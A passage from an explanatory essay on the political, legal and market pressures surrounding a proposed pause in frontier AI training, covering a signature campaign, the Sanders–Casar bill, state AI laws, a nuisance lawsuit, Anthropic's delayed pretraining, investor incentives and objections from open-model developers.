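The creators have over 300 million subscribers between them, but many people subscribe to several of the channels, and subscribers have not necessarily signed anything. Diario TI reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the campaign, sponsors some of the creators' videos about AI safety, although the campaign says it paid nobody to join. The center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

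The campaign began after the companies had endorsed pacing, so it can't have caused those endorsements. It cites them as a reason for governments to act. In November Trump still opposed global rules, and it is too early to tell whether the campaign has changed anyone's vote. Its supporters may also want different laws from one another. One creator said she signed to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation. A limit on frontier training would do little about misinformation from models that already exist.

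### The threat of law

The flu researchers paused in 2012 partly because they feared a government would stop them. For AI, the most drastic federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would stop developers from training or modifying any model that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

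The bill gives opponents of AI a way to prolong the pause, because senators could refuse to confirm the department's leaders or Congress could underfund the department.

The bill is a weak threat for now. It had not got beyond committee when The Standard described it, and an executive order rules out mandatory licensing of new models. In the example with five developers, a 2% chance of a legally required 12-month halt would make developer E accept a halt only about five days longer.

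State laws are a more immediate threat but require less. A California bill would have required yearly outside audits of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The next year he signed a milder bill after legislators removed its audit requirement. The new law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The maximum fines, $1 million in California and $3 million for repeated violations in New York, are far too small to enforce a pause.

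These laws put pressure on developers mainly because each state can write its own. A company that faces many different rules has reason to support one national standard, though it may also hope that this standard will be weaker and override the state laws. In December 2025 Trump weakened the threat of state laws by ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them. Companies accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord two years after Newsom's veto, but the incidents of summer 2026 are at least as plausible a reason as fear of state legislation.

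Four advocacy groups have also asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. They argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance and quote the executives' warnings as evidence. An order would stop all five companies at once without a vote or the risk of breaking competition law. But a judge would be reluctant to shut down such a large industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened yet, and the order would not bind Chinese developers. The case also gives executives a reason to speak less openly about danger.

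### Investors

On 30 November Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining of its next model. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but there are two other explanations.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that a major stock index was adding Anthropic at the close of trading, so funds that track the index had to buy shares. Anthropic had also told investors on 26 October that it would delay pretraining by more than a month, so the delay was not entirely news. The safest conclusion is that a six-week delay did not worry investors enough to outweigh the other influences on the share price, though a year's delay might.

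Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic also faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close allies. But the company had disclosed the delay in October, so criticism of its November listing can't have caused the decision to delay.

### Pressure to keep going

Investors have more reason to oppose a long halt. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and it warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Its directors now answer to shareholders who bought on the expectation of growth. Listing also helps outsiders, because a company that misleads investors about a pause can face legal action.

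Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI. If that is right, a slowdown that cut the value of those shares by a quarter would lower the whole market by 10% and hurt many voters' savings. A politician could reasonably expect even voters who told pollsters that AI was moving too fast to be angry about those losses.

Trump's main argument against slowing down is rivalry with China. Amodei himself says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the United States could lose its lead if it halted alone for long. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called pacing a "Cold War tactic". The American objection is strongest against a halt by the United States alone, while the Chinese objection is strongest against a joint speed limit that would preserve the US lead. A joint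 capability threshold would avoid much of both objections.

Trump has also called claims about the risks of AI a "hoax" and said he would do nothing to "stifle" the technology, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. Such statements make a federal halt less likely, so companies risk less by refusing a voluntary one. They also give companies that want a slowdown reason to think the government may not help them enforce it. The Accord, by contrast, allows that its steps might later become law.

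Supporters and opponents of AI regulation have both spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. A legislator who votes for a halt may therefore face a well-funded opponent, even if polls show public support for a halt.

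Developers of open models also have reasons to resist. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) argued that public access makes AI safer because more people can examine it, and that tight control by a few companies is dangerous. Smaller companies share the second concern. Aidan Gomez of Cohere wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express. This is a strong argument against letting the leading companies decide alone, but a weaker one against a limit set by a legislature.

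Many of these developers adapt models that others have published. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban them from modifying or fine-tuning any model above its threshold during the pause, which probably includes the best open-weight models. An exception for small changes to models that are already public would give these developers less reason to fight the bill. But the exception would be easy to abuse, because fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards.
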